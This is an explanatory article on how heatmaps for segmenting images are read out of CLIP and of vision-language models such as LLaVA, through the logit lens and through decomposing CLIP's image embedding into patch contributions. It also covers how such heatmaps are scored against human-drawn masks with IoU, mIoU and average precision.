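# Locating and segmenting objects by decoding image patches into words

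## Image patches, word scores and heatmaps

Image segmentation is the task of marking which pixels of a picture belong to which object. Engineers usually train segmentation systems on masks, pictures where people have labelled the object's pixels by hand. Models that link images to language can segment images without this training. They cut each picture into small squares, called patches, and keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. Scoring each vector against a word such as "cat" and putting the scores back where the patches were produces a heatmap, a grid of numbers for how strongly each part of the picture matches the word. Keeping only the parts that score above some cut-off turns the heatmap into a segmentation.

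These maps are interesting partly because nobody trained the models to produce them, and partly because they are useful. Models that describe pictures sometimes mention objects that are not there. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used word scores on image patches to detect these errors and to outline real objects.

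CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that give matching images and captions similar vectors. Here, a vision-language model (VLM) means a language model that takes image vectors alongside text and writes text in reply. Many VLMs contain CLIP's image encoder.

### From pixels to patch vectors

The encoder is a vision transformer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network designed for sequences of words, to pieces of an image. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into squares of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. A 336 by 336 image with 14-pixel patches gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, which a trained matrix maps to a fixed-length vector, with 1,024 numbers in the "Large" model.

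The transformer receives the patches as a single row, so the encoder adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that these position vectors hold no information about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, so the network must learn from data which patches are neighbours. They also put an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the row. It corresponds to no patch, and its value at the end of the network represents the whole image.

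The 577 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in the Large model. Each layer makes two changes to a vector z:

z → z + attention(norm(z))

z → z + MLP(norm(z))

Here norm is a rescaling step and the MLP is a small network that works on each vector separately. Attention and the MLP each add to the vector instead of replacing it, so every position carries a running sum from the first layer to the last, called the residual stream. The final vector therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added, and much of the analysis of CLIP relies on this.

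Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes positive weights over all positions that sum to one, multiplies every position's vector by a trained matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel (16 in the Large model). An attention map shows the weights that the class token gives to the patches. But the patches also attend to each other, so after a few layers the vector at a patch may hold information from anywhere in the image, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that the vector still describes that patch's 14 by 14 pixels.

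### How CLIP matches pictures with phrases

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of 32,768 pairs, they computed the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one) between every image and every text, about a billion combinations. They then adjusted the image and text encoders to raise each image's similarity to its own text and lower its similarity to the other texts in the batch. They had first tried a model that predicted the caption's exact words, but dropped it because it learned much more slowly.

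The training signal is therefore a match between a whole picture and a whole text. A caption like "my cat on the sofa" gives no hint of where in the frame the cat is. In the transformer version of CLIP, moreover, the image's vector comes from the class token alone. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write it as

M_image(I) = P · ViT(I)

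where ViT(I) is the final class-token vector for image I and P is a trained matrix that maps it into the space CLIP's images and texts share.

CLIP classifies a picture by encoding a sentence for each candidate label, such as "A photo of a cat.", and picking the one most similar to the image. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million training examples. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot transfer, meaning that the model had no training on that dataset. Zero-shot segmentation similarly means producing a mask for a named object with a model that had no training on masks for that task. The model may still have seen such objects in training, since CLIP's 400 million web images must include many cats.

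The wording of the text matters because each score compares a patch's vector with the text's vector. Putting labels into the sentence template raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare label. A bare word can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the text encoder cannot tell them apart from the name alone. A heatmap for "crane" has the same ambiguity.

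### How a vision-language model takes in an image

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built a VLM named LLaVA by joining CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an openly available language model. The language model does not get the class token's summary. It gets the grid of patch vectors, and a small trained projection first converts each of these to the length of the language model's own word vectors. The converted vectors are the image tokens, and they enter the sequence next to the words of the prompt. (Some newer models merge a few neighbouring patches into one image token.)

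Much of the research on image tokens uses LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single projection matrix with a two-layer network and moved to 336-pixel images. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the projection takes in 1,024 numbers per patch and puts out 4,096, according to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). The same model has 24 encoder layers and 32 language-model layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Each patch becomes one image token, so the language model receives 576 image tokens. This one-to-one correspondence makes a heatmap possible. Jiang and colleagues left another VLM, InstructBLIP, out of their localization work because they could not rely on its image tokens to keep the patch layout.

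Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the projection, on 595,000 pictures with captions, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained the projection and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images, with the encoder still frozen. In both stages the training loss covers only the words of the answer, so no image token has a correct output of its own.

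In the language model, unlike in the encoder, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. When the image comes before the question, as in the set-up Jiang and colleagues describe, the image tokens cannot contain information about the question, so a heatmap read from them will be the same whatever the user asks.

### The logit lens, and two meanings of a score

A language model's last matrix is the unembedding matrix, W_U. It turns a hidden vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one, and a softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In a blog post, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried applying this final step early, to vectors from the middle of the language model GPT-2:

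p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here h is the residual-stream vector at some layer and position, and norm is the normalization that the model applies before its last matrix. In the largest GPT-2, the calculation converts 1,600 numbers into 50,257 probabilities. The post named the technique the logit lens, after the logits, which are the scores before the softmax. The intermediate guesses made sense. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, the middle layers' guesses included "enormous" and "massive", and over the layers the guesses converged on the model's final prediction. The post's explanation is that each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the network gains little by changing its coordinates between layers, and a matrix made for the last layer can still read an earlier one. nostalgebraist also cautioned that the lens captures only some of the information in a vector, because some of it may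 not be expressible as scores over words.

Applied to a text token, the lens gives a guess at the next word and hardly ever the word at that position. But Jiang and colleagues, and independently Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found that in the later layers of LLaVA-1.5 an image token often decodes to a word for what its patch shows.

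A patch's score for "cat" can thus mean either of two things. With CLIP, it is a similarity, computed as the dot product of the patch's vector, mapped into the shared space, and the vector of a text such as "An image of a cat". The text can be any phrase. The score has no fixed range and can be negative, so it is informative only when compared with the scores of other patches or other phrases.

With a VLM, the score is the probability of a vocabulary token. The probabilities of all tokens sum to one, so a higher score for one token leaves less for the others. On patches that showed a patterned sweater, Neo and colleagues found the fragment "swe" but also "diam" and "cross", for the diamonds and crosses in the pattern. A patch that decodes to "diam" has less probability left for "swe", even though it shows the sweater. "Sweater" is also not a single token in this vocabulary, so anyone who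 wants a score for the whole word must decide how to combine the scores of its pieces.

### From 576 scores to a mask

Take a 336 by 336 photograph of a cat on a sofa, and suppose that LLaVA-1.5 has processed it and that the logit lens has given each image token a probability for "cat". Number the tokens from 0 to 575, left to right and top to bottom. Token number n then sits in row ⌊n/24⌋ and in the column given by the remainder, both counted from zero, and its patch starts 14 pixels further along for every column and 14 further down for every row. Four of the 576 might look like this (the scores are invented for illustration):

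| Token | Row, column | Pixels across | Pixels down | What the patch shows | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1, 6 | 84–97 | 14–27 | wall | 0.001 |
| 250 | 10, 10 | 140–153 | 140–153 | the cat's face | 0.62 |
| 378 | 15, 18 | 252–265 | 210–223 | tip of the tail, and some sofa | 0.12 |
| 412 | 17, 4 | 56–69 | 238–251 | cushion beside the cat | 0.04 |

The scores, arranged by row and column, form the heatmap. Jiang and colleagues enlarge the 24 by 24 grid to the size of the image, so that every pixel has a score. They then apply a threshold, counting pixels above it as the object and the rest as background. With a threshold of 0.1, the segmentation includes the face and the tail. Raising it to 0.2 removes the tail, and lowering it to 0.03 adds the cushion. Gandelsman and colleagues threshold CLIP's similarity scores in much the same way.

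The outline is coarse because each score covers 196 pixels. A tail thinner than a patch, for example, gets the same score as the bits of sofa in that patch. Measuring how good the outlines are requires comparing them with human-drawn masks over many images.

### Why the result was unexpected

Neither kind of training uses patch labels. CLIP's loss compares whole images with whole texts, using the class token to represent each image, and the patch vectors from the encoder's last layer don't affect it. A network could reach a low loss even with the evidence for "cat" scattered over the whole grid, so Gandelsman and colleagues describe the localization they found as emergent.

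It is harder to explain why the logit lens works on image patches in VLMs. Neo and colleagues note that it works on text because pretraining makes a language model predict the next token at every position, so each layer moves the vector towards some word. At an image position there is no next word to predict. The projection doesn't translate patches into words either, since its outputs are meaningless when decoded through the vocabulary. The words appear only later, inside the language model. Earlier research on vision transformers also disagreed about where information is stored. Some studies suggested that information about an object stays at the object's own patches, and others that information about the whole image gathers in a few background patches with unusually large vectors.

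Neo and colleagues' tentative explanation is that transformers may build their predictions by strengthening concepts that correspond to vocabulary words, and that a language model that learned to do this on text may also do it with image tokens. This fits the way the words emerge over the layers, but their experiments do not test it directly.

The result is somewhat less surprising because LLaVA's training included information about location. Liu and colleagues produced their question-and-answer data by giving a text-only GPT-4 the captions and bounding boxes (rectangles drawn around objects) of photographs, and some of the resulting questions are about where objects are and their positions relative to one another. For LLaVA-1.5, they added two datasets that tie phrases to regions of an image, Visual Genome and RefCOCO, and reported that these improved the model's ability to localize fine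 detail. The model received all of this as text to read or produce, never as labels on image tokens. "Zero-shot" in this setting therefore means only that the model had no masks to learn from.

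## How a heatmap is scored against a human-drawn mask

A thresholded heatmap can look convincing on a few chosen pictures and still be poor on most others, so researchers compute heatmaps for many images that have masks and measure how well the two agree. Every step involves a choice, and some choices change the final score by ten points or more.

### From patch scores to a pixel mask

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) set out a protocol that Gandelsman and colleagues later applied to CLIP. The protocol enlarges the patch grid by bilinear interpolation, so each pixel gets a weighted average of the scores at the four nearest patch centres, with nearer centres counting for more. If a patch on the cat's face scores 0.62 and the patch beside it scores 0.12, a pixel a quarter of the way from the first centre to the second gets 0.495, and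 a pixel halfway gets 0.37. Interpolation smooths the mask's jagged edges but adds no information, since every pixel's value still comes from the same few hundred patch scores.

The next step is to threshold each heatmap, which Chefer and colleagues do at its own mean. They state this rule for pixel accuracy and presumably also use it for their overlap score, which needs a yes-or-no mask too. The rule doesn't require a human-drawn mask, but its result depends heavily on how the scores are spread. If 20 of 576 patches have a probability of 0.5 for "cat" and the rest have 0.001, the mean is about 0.018, and a cushion patch scoring 0.04 would count as part of the cat. The rule also marks something in every image unless all the scores are equal, so a heatmap for "dog" on the same photograph would produce a mask too.

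Before applying the threshold, Gandelsman and colleagues subtract from each heatmap the average of the heatmaps for all the ImageNet class descriptions. This removes whatever a patch contributes regardless of the word.

Another common approach is to rescale each heatmap and cut it at a fixed value, but this can favor some methods over others. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed this for methods that locate objects using models trained only on whole-image labels, a close relative of the CLIP case. Researchers in that field usually set the threshold at 0.2. The early method, class activation mapping (CAM), reads a heatmap off the last layers of an image classifier, and the heatmap tends to peak on one distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face. Later methods spread the scores over the whole body. At a fixed threshold,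 the spread-out maps gave larger and better boxes, but most of the advantage disappeared when each method was given its own best threshold. Earlier papers had reported a rise in localization scores from 49.4% to 62.3% on a dataset of bird photographs. When all methods were tuned equally under a shared protocol, the best of five later methods beat CAM by 0.2 points on average over three datasets.

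### Counting the patches

Take an image of 576 patches in which the object covers 144. The heatmap, after thresholding, marks 180 patches, and 120 of these are on the object. So the mask has 120 correct object patches, 60 background patches marked by mistake, 24 object patches missed, and 372 background patches correctly left out. (Counting in pixels gives the same percentages if every patch is wholly object or wholly background.)

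Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that are labeled correctly: (120 + 372) / 576 = 85.4%. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, print the formula as true positives divided by all pixels. Read literally, that would give 20.8% here, because it leaves out the correctly labeled background pixels.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. For the object, this is 120 / (120 + 60 + 24) = 58.8%. For the background, it is 372 / (372 + 60 + 24) = 81.6%. The mean of the two, called mean IoU or mIoU, is 70.2%.

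The heatmap's scores change with the threshold. The table also includes a stricter threshold, which marks only 80 patches, and two masks made without a heatmap.

| Mask | Patches marked | Of these, on the object | Pixel accuracy | Object IoU | Background IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle threshold | 180 | 120 | 85.4% | 58.8% | 81.6% | 70.2% |
| Strict threshold | 80 | 72 | 86.1% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 65.7% |
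| Everything marked | 576 | 144 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Nothing marked | 0 | 0 | 75.0% | 0% | 75.0% | 37.5% |

The strict mask misses half of the object but still has the higher pixel accuracy, because it makes few mistakes on the background, which is most of the picture. Guillaumin, Küttel and Ferrari (2014), in *ImageNet Auto-Annotation with Segmentation Propagation*, prefer IoU for this reason. They show one mask with 95% accuracy and an IoU of 21%, and another with 94% accuracy and an IoU of 60%.

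IoU counts only the object, so an empty mask scores zero. Averaging in the background's IoU gives an empty mask some credit again. The one in the table gets an mIoU of 37.5%, and it would get 45% on an image where the object covers only a tenth of the frame. The average a paper uses matters, because the same mask could score 58.8% in one paper and 70.2% in another. Chefer and colleagues don't say which they use where they define their metrics, but Kurek and colleagues, who built on their code, say that they average two classes, foreground and background. On datasets with many categories, mIoU can also mean the average over categories.

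### Scores that need no threshold

Average precision avoids the choice of threshold by using all of them. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the mask covers. Choe and colleagues define pixel average precision as

PxAP = Σ precision(τₗ) × [recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁)]

where the thresholds τₗ run from the strictest to the loosest. In the example, the strict mask has a precision of 90% and a recall of 50%, the middle mask 66.7% and 83.3%, and the mask that marks everything 25% and 100%. With only these three thresholds, the sum is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.667 × 0.333 + 0.25 × 0.167, or about 71.4%. A real calculation uses many more. A heatmap of random numbers would have a precision near 25% at every threshold, so its average precision would be about 25%.

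Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of all test images before computing the sum. Because raw scores vary a lot between images, they first rescale every heatmap so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 1. This makes the images comparable but removes information about how strong each response was. A heatmap whose highest probability for "cat" is 0.002 ends up with the same maximum as one whose highest is 0.6.

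Average precision and mIoU can rank methods differently. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) tested the plain logit lens on the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B against a control lens built from randomly chosen attention heads. The logit lens scored slightly lower than the control on mIoU (0.161 against 0.167) but much higher on average precision (0.374 against 0.302). This may be because the logit lens ordered the patches better but no single threshold suited all the images.

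### One number for many images

Cumulative IoU, or cIoU, is the sum of the intersections over the whole dataset divided by the sum of the unions. Large objects dominate it, so a method that fails on small objects can still have a respectable cIoU. Suppose a test set contains the example image and a second image, in which the object covers 4 patches and the heatmap marks 6, with 1 in common. The second image's IoU is 1/9, or 11.1%. The average IoU of the two images is 35.0%, but cIoU is (120 + 1) / (204 + 9) = 56.8%.

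The pointing test is much less strict. It takes the highest-scoring position in each heatmap and counts a hit if that position falls on the object. The score is the share of images with a hit. A heatmap that marks only one patch on the cat's ear passes, though its IoU with a cat of 144 patches is 0.7%. A hit shows that the method can locate the object, which is enough for some uses, but gives little information about how well it traces the outline.

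### The test images

Guillaumin and colleagues made ImageNet-Segmentation, the dataset in the protocol of Chefer and colleagues, to test their program, which had automatically segmented about 500,000 ImageNet pictures of animals and instruments. They took 10 random images from each of 446 classes and paid several workers per image on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to outline the main object. After they discarded 184 images that had no good outline, 4,276 images from 445 classes remained, with 6,225 masks. The masks only separate object from background. Gandelsman and colleagues call the images part of ImageNet's validation set, while Guillaumin and colleagues describe them as random images from each class. The difference could matter because the training data of an ImageNet classifier might have included some of these images with their labels, though not with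 masks.

COCO is a harder test because its everyday photographs often show objects from several categories, some of them small or partly hidden. Annotators outlined the objects of 80 categories, so a researcher can make one heatmap per category and compare it with that category's masks. Feucht and colleagues did this on the 2014 validation images, but only for categories whose name is a single token in the model's vocabulary. For the Qwen3 models, these are 56 of the 80.

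The RefCOCO sets use COCO photographs and add phrases that pick out one object, such as "the cat on the left", and the correct mask is that object's. RefCOCO+ avoids words about position, and RefCOCOg has longer phrases. A heatmap for a single word is often not enough for these sets. If a photograph shows two cats of equal size, a heatmap for "cat" that covers both perfectly has an IoU of 50% with the cat on the left. With a VLM whose image tokens come before the phrase, the heatmap method also has to combine the scores for "cat" and "left" afterwards, and few patches are likely to decode to "left".

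In their tests, Gandelsman and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues supply the name of an object that is in the picture. Choe and colleagues recommend this because it separates finding an object from recognizing it. However, the scores then give no information about what a heatmap looks like when the object is absent, which is what someone trying to detect objects that a VLM has hallucinated most needs to know.

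### Centred objects and trivial baselines

Photographs with one main object tend to show it large and near the middle. Guillaumin and colleagues ran GrabCut, a tool that separates regions by colour, from a window in the centre of each image, without any information about what the object was. GrabCut reached 73.4% pixel accuracy on ImageNet-Segmentation, more than the 67.8% that Chefer and colleagues later measured there for the attention map of a trained classifier. GrabCut's object IoU was only 24.0%, which is another reason to distrust pixel accuracy.

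Choe and colleagues used an even simpler baseline, a smooth round blob in the middle of the frame, identical for every image. On OpenImages photographs with human-drawn masks, the blob had an average precision of 45.8%. CAM averaged 59.1% over three networks, closing about a quarter of the gap between the blob and a perfect score. On the bird photographs, where they scored boxes, the methods scored lower than the blob in 66% of the trials with randomly chosen settings. Chefer and colleagues and Gandelsman and colleagues compare their heatmaps with those of other methods but not with a blob, so their results don't show how much of each score comes from the objects' usual position.

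When each image contains a single object, a heatmap can also score well while ignoring the word. Attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers, produces the same heatmap for every class, yet it ranked third of six methods by mIoU in the comparison by Chefer and colleagues. ImageNet-Segmentation is therefore a fair test of whether a method finds the main object, but a weak test of whether it finds the object the word names. COCO is better for testing the latter because its scenes contain different kinds of objects.

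### Patch size, and scoring by patch

A mask made of whole patches can't reach an IoU of 100% unless the object's edges line up with the patch grid. For a pole 7 pixels wide inside a column of 14-pixel patches, marking the whole column gives an IoU of 50%, and no other choice of patches does better. A square object 140 pixels wide, lying half a patch off the grid in both directions, can reach about 84%. Interpolating between patch scores sometimes helps a little, when the resulting edge happens to fall in the right place. The loss is largest for small or thin objects and for models that merge several patches into one image token.

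Feucht and colleagues avoid the ceiling by comparing at the scale of image tokens instead of enlarging the heatmap. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what each token holds, but it requires a rule for patches that are part cat and part sofa, and the score depends on the rule. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) needed such a rule for training. They laid each object's bounding box over the token grid and counted every token that overlapped the box as object, including tokens in the corners that show only sofa. If an any-overlap rule were applied to masks, the column of patches that scores 50% on the pole by pixels would get a perfect score, so scores from the two scales shouldn't be ranked together.

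### What the mask leaves out

A human-drawn mask marks the whole object, but a model may need only part of it to choose a label. Chefer and colleagues note that explainability researchers disagree on whether a good heatmap should cover every pixel of the object or just the few places that decided the label. The model may also rely on evidence outside the object. In an example by Choe and colleagues, pictures of ducks usually show water and often don't show the duck's feet, so water can be the better clue. A faithful heatmap would then give the water higher scores than the feet, and no threshold could turn it into the duck's outline. A low IoU alone therefore can't be used to tell whether the heatmap method is bad or the model relies on the surroundings.

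### Thresholds tuned on masks

A method is not fully zero-shot if someone picks its threshold by trying several on images with masks and keeping the best, because that choice uses the masks. Choe and colleagues call this implicit supervision and list zero-shot learning among the fields it affects. To measure how useful the tuning images are, they trained a simple segmentation network directly on the OpenImages masks that the other methods had used for tuning, with five images per class. It reached an average precision of 68.7%, compared with 59.5% for the best of the tuned methods.

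They address this by fixing the number of images with masks that every method may use for tuning and keeping these apart from the test images. Feucht and colleagues similarly choose the threshold on 128 random COCO images and report mIoU on 512 others. They take each token's highest probability over all layers, so they don't also have to choose a layer. Separating the images prevents them from fitting the threshold to the test set, but the method still uses masks from 128 images.

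Tuning on the masks weakens a zero-shot claim more when the researcher tunes more settings. A single threshold is one number, which can't hold enough information to show a model where objects are. Choosing the layer, prompt wording and normalization on the same masks gives more room for fitting, so the resulting gains are weaker evidence of what the model had learned on its own. The mean threshold of Chefer and colleagues and average precision don't need a tuned threshold, so they are a safer basis for a zero-shot claim, provided that nobody used masks to choose the other settings.

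## Splitting CLIP's image embedding into patch contributions

CLIP produces one vector for the whole image, but a heatmap needs a score for every patch. The class token's final vector is the sum of what the layers added to it, and most of what the attention layers added came from the patches, in amounts that can be computed. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore split the image embedding into one piece per patch and score each piece against a text, without training anything.

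### Unrolling the class token

Let Zˡ stand for the vectors after layer l, one per position, and let the subscript "cls" pick out the class token's vector. Every layer adds an attention output and an MLP output, so unrolling the sum from the last layer back to the start gives

ViT(I) = [Z⁰]_cls + Σ_l [attentionˡ]_cls + Σ_l [MLPˡ]_cls

Multiplication by the matrix P distributes over this sum, so each term can be projected separately into the space that CLIP's images and texts share, then compared with any text by dot product. Each projected term is a direct contribution, meaning what a component itself adds to the output, excluding its effect through later layers. The starting term [Z⁰]_cls is the same for every image, so it can't help distinguish a cat from a dog.

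The attention terms split further, because the class token receives a weighted sum over all positions from each head. Position i contributes through head h of layer l the vector

x(i,l,h) = α(i,l,h) · W_VO(l,h) · z(i,l−1)

Here z is the vector at position i as it enters the layer, α is the weight that the class token gives to that position, and W_VO is a trained matrix that determines what the head copies from a position. The weights come from a softmax, which is not linear. But once the model has processed an image, the weights are just numbers, and for that image the output is a plain sum. Projecting each piece into the shared space, adding up over layers and heads, and comparing with a text t gives the heatmap:

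c(i,l,h) = P · x(i,l,h)

c(i) = Σ_l Σ_h c(i,l,h)

score(i,t) = ⟨c(i), M_text(t)⟩

For a 336-pixel image, the Large model has 577 positions × 24 layers × 16 heads, which gives 221,568 vectors of 768 numbers each. Summing over layers and heads reduces these to one vector per position.

A patch needs both attention and relevant content to score well. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.05 to a patch on the cat's face and 0.10 to a patch on the cushion. After W_VO and P, the face vector has a dot product of 2.0 with "cat" and the cushion vector has 0.1. The head then adds 0.10 to the face's score and 0.01 to the cushion's, even though the cushion got twice the attention.

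Because the pieces add up to the image embedding, the patch scores, plus the scores of the terms that belong to no patch, sum to the dot product of the image and text embeddings. A patch with a score of 0.12 therefore adds 0.12 to the image's dot product with "cat", and a patch with a negative score lowers it. CLIP's cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the two vectors, but that factor is the same for every patch. *TraceCLIP* (2026) reuses these contributions as local features for segmentation.

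### The terms that the heatmap leaves out

Some terms don't correspond to any patch on the grid. The MLP terms come from the class token's own vector, and the class token also attends to itself, which gives a contribution at position 0. Gandelsman and colleagues drop both, after testing how much this affects zero-shot accuracy. They use mean-ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over a set of images, here the ImageNet validation set. If the contribution matters for telling images apart, accuracy should fall. They tested three models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP trained on a public dataset.

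| Model | Accuracy, nothing removed | MLP terms averaged | Class token's own term averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

The two larger models lose less than two points in every case. The approximation is worse for the smallest, which loses about three. ViT-B-16 loses slightly less from averaging both terms than from averaging the MLP terms alone, so a difference of a few tenths of a point probably means little. Mean-ablation keeps whatever a term adds to every image, so the dropped terms could still be large even though they do little to separate ImageNet's classes. The test also covers only class names, and the dropped terms might matter more for other words, such as colours or positions.

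The attention layers don't contribute equally either. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all attention layers except the last four with their averages across images, and accuracy barely changed. When they averaged the last four as well, it dropped sharply. In ViT-L, those four layers have 64 of the 384 heads. When they kept only those heads, replaced each head's output with an approximation built from 60 text descriptions, and averaged everything else, accuracy was still 72.77%. Nearly all the information that CLIP uses to classify ImageNet pictures therefore reaches the output directly through these layers.

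Many versions of CLIP also apply a normalization step just before the matrix P, and this step is not linear:

LN(x) = γ ∗ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the class token's final vector, γ and β are learned vectors, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. Because σ depends on all the contributions together, Gandelsman and colleagues record μ and σ while the model processes the image and then treat them as constants. They include the scaling in P and split the leftover constant equally among the attention terms. Every patch gets the same share, so the whole heatmap shifts up or down without changing its pattern.

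With μ and σ fixed in this way, the sum is still exact for that image. It doesn't predict the effect of covering a patch, because covering one would change σ, the attention weights and the vectors in later layers.

For a heatmap, the most important omission is probably indirect effects. By the last four layers, some twenty rounds of attention have mixed the patch vectors. If a sofa patch has taken in information about the cat, and a late head passes it on to the class token, the method attributes that contribution to the sofa. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) state that the token in each term of their extension of the method is a token in the component's input, not in the input image.

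The segmentation scores are some evidence that the mixing is limited in practice. On ImageNet-Segmentation, Gandelsman and colleagues got an mIoU of 54.5%, higher than the attention maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps they compared with. This would be surprising if late patch vectors mostly described other parts of the picture.

### Subtracting the average heatmap

Some patches score high for almost any text. CLIP's vectors for "An image of a cat" and "An image of a tractor" have a good deal in common, and a patch whose contribution points in the common direction will match both. This is why Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class descriptions. Here is the calculation for three patches, with invented numbers:

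| Patch | Score for "cat" | Average score over all class descriptions | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Bright window | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cushion | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Before the correction, the window scores nearly as high for "cat" as the cat does, so a threshold at the mean, 0.09, would mark both. After the correction, the mean is 0.04 and only the face scores above it.

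The subtraction is the same as changing the text vector. If t̄ is the average of the class descriptions' vectors, then

⟨c(i), t⟩ − average over k of ⟨c(i), t_k⟩ = ⟨c(i), t − t̄⟩

so the corrected heatmap scores each patch against whatever sets "cat" apart from the average class. It follows that the result depends on the list of classes. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the average heatmap will already be fairly high on patches that show a dog, and the correction takes more away from "dog" than from "tractor". Someone segmenting street scenes might do better with a list of things found in streets. The correction needs no masks, so the method remains zero-shot. But the published results table has only one version of the method, and it is hard to know how much of the score is due to this step.

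Another method compares the heatmaps for two descriptions. Subtracting the heatmap for "dog" from the heatmap for "cat" shows which areas make the image more similar to "cat" than to "dog". Gandelsman and colleagues show examples in which these areas match what one description mentions and the other doesn't. This can help explain why CLIP preferred one label to another.

### Heatmaps for single heads

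Summing over heads hides any differences between them. For a single head, ⟨c(i,l,h), M_text(t)⟩ gives a heatmap of how much each patch i contributes through that head to the embedding's match with the text t. Choosing the text is difficult because a head that responds to colour will give a poor heatmap for "cat".

Gandelsman and colleagues choose the texts with an algorithm called TextSpan. They start from 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT and collect a head's outputs over many images. The algorithm finds the description whose direction accounts for the most variance in the outputs, removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats. For some heads in ViT-L, the chosen descriptions have an obvious theme. One head in the second-to-last layer gets "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and others get colours, letters or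 numbers of objects.

The heatmaps often fit the labels. One head in the same layer gets descriptions of places, such as "Image taken in Thailand". For a picture with the Eiffel Tower, its strongest description is "Photo taken in Paris, France", which comes from the patches that show the tower. For the direction labelled "isosceles triangle", the patches with triangles contribute the most. No dataset has masks for "the part of the picture that suggests Paris", so the evidence is a set of example images rather than an IoU score.

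The labels also don't fit every head. One head four layers from the end gets the labels "A bowl", "A bottle", "Nostalgic pathways", "A laptop" and "Reflective ocean view". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads have no coherent role, that the pool of descriptions lacks the right one, or that some heads only make sense in combination.

A test on the Waterbirds dataset gives better evidence that the labels reflect what the heads do for CLIP's output. The dataset consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and models tend to go wrong when the background doesn't suit the bird. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each head they had labelled as being about location with its average. For ViT-L, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. But doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five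 tries, so about ten points of the gain may have little to do with the labels. For ViT-H, accuracy on the worst combination only rose from 37.2% to 43.3%.

### The neurons behind the patch vectors

Dropping the MLP terms at the class token doesn't remove the MLPs from the account. They also change the patch vectors, and the late attention layers pass these changes on. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, follow this route for single neurons. A neuron is one unit of an MLP. At position i it has an activation p(i), a number that depends on the image, and it adds p(i) times a fixed vector w to the position's vector. The neuron's second-order effect is what reaches the output from this addition through later attention heads:

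φ = Σ_l′ Σ_h Σ_i [p(i) · α(i,l′,h)] · [P · W_VO(l′,h) · w]

The sum runs over every layer l′ after the neuron's own. The first bracket depends on the image and the second doesn't.

OpenAI's ViT-B-32 has twelve layers. The neurons with large second-order effects are in layers 8 to 10 (counting from zero), just before the attention layers with the largest direct contributions. Each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. Its effect points in nearly the same direction in the shared space across those images, so the researchers can compare that direction with the vector for "cat".

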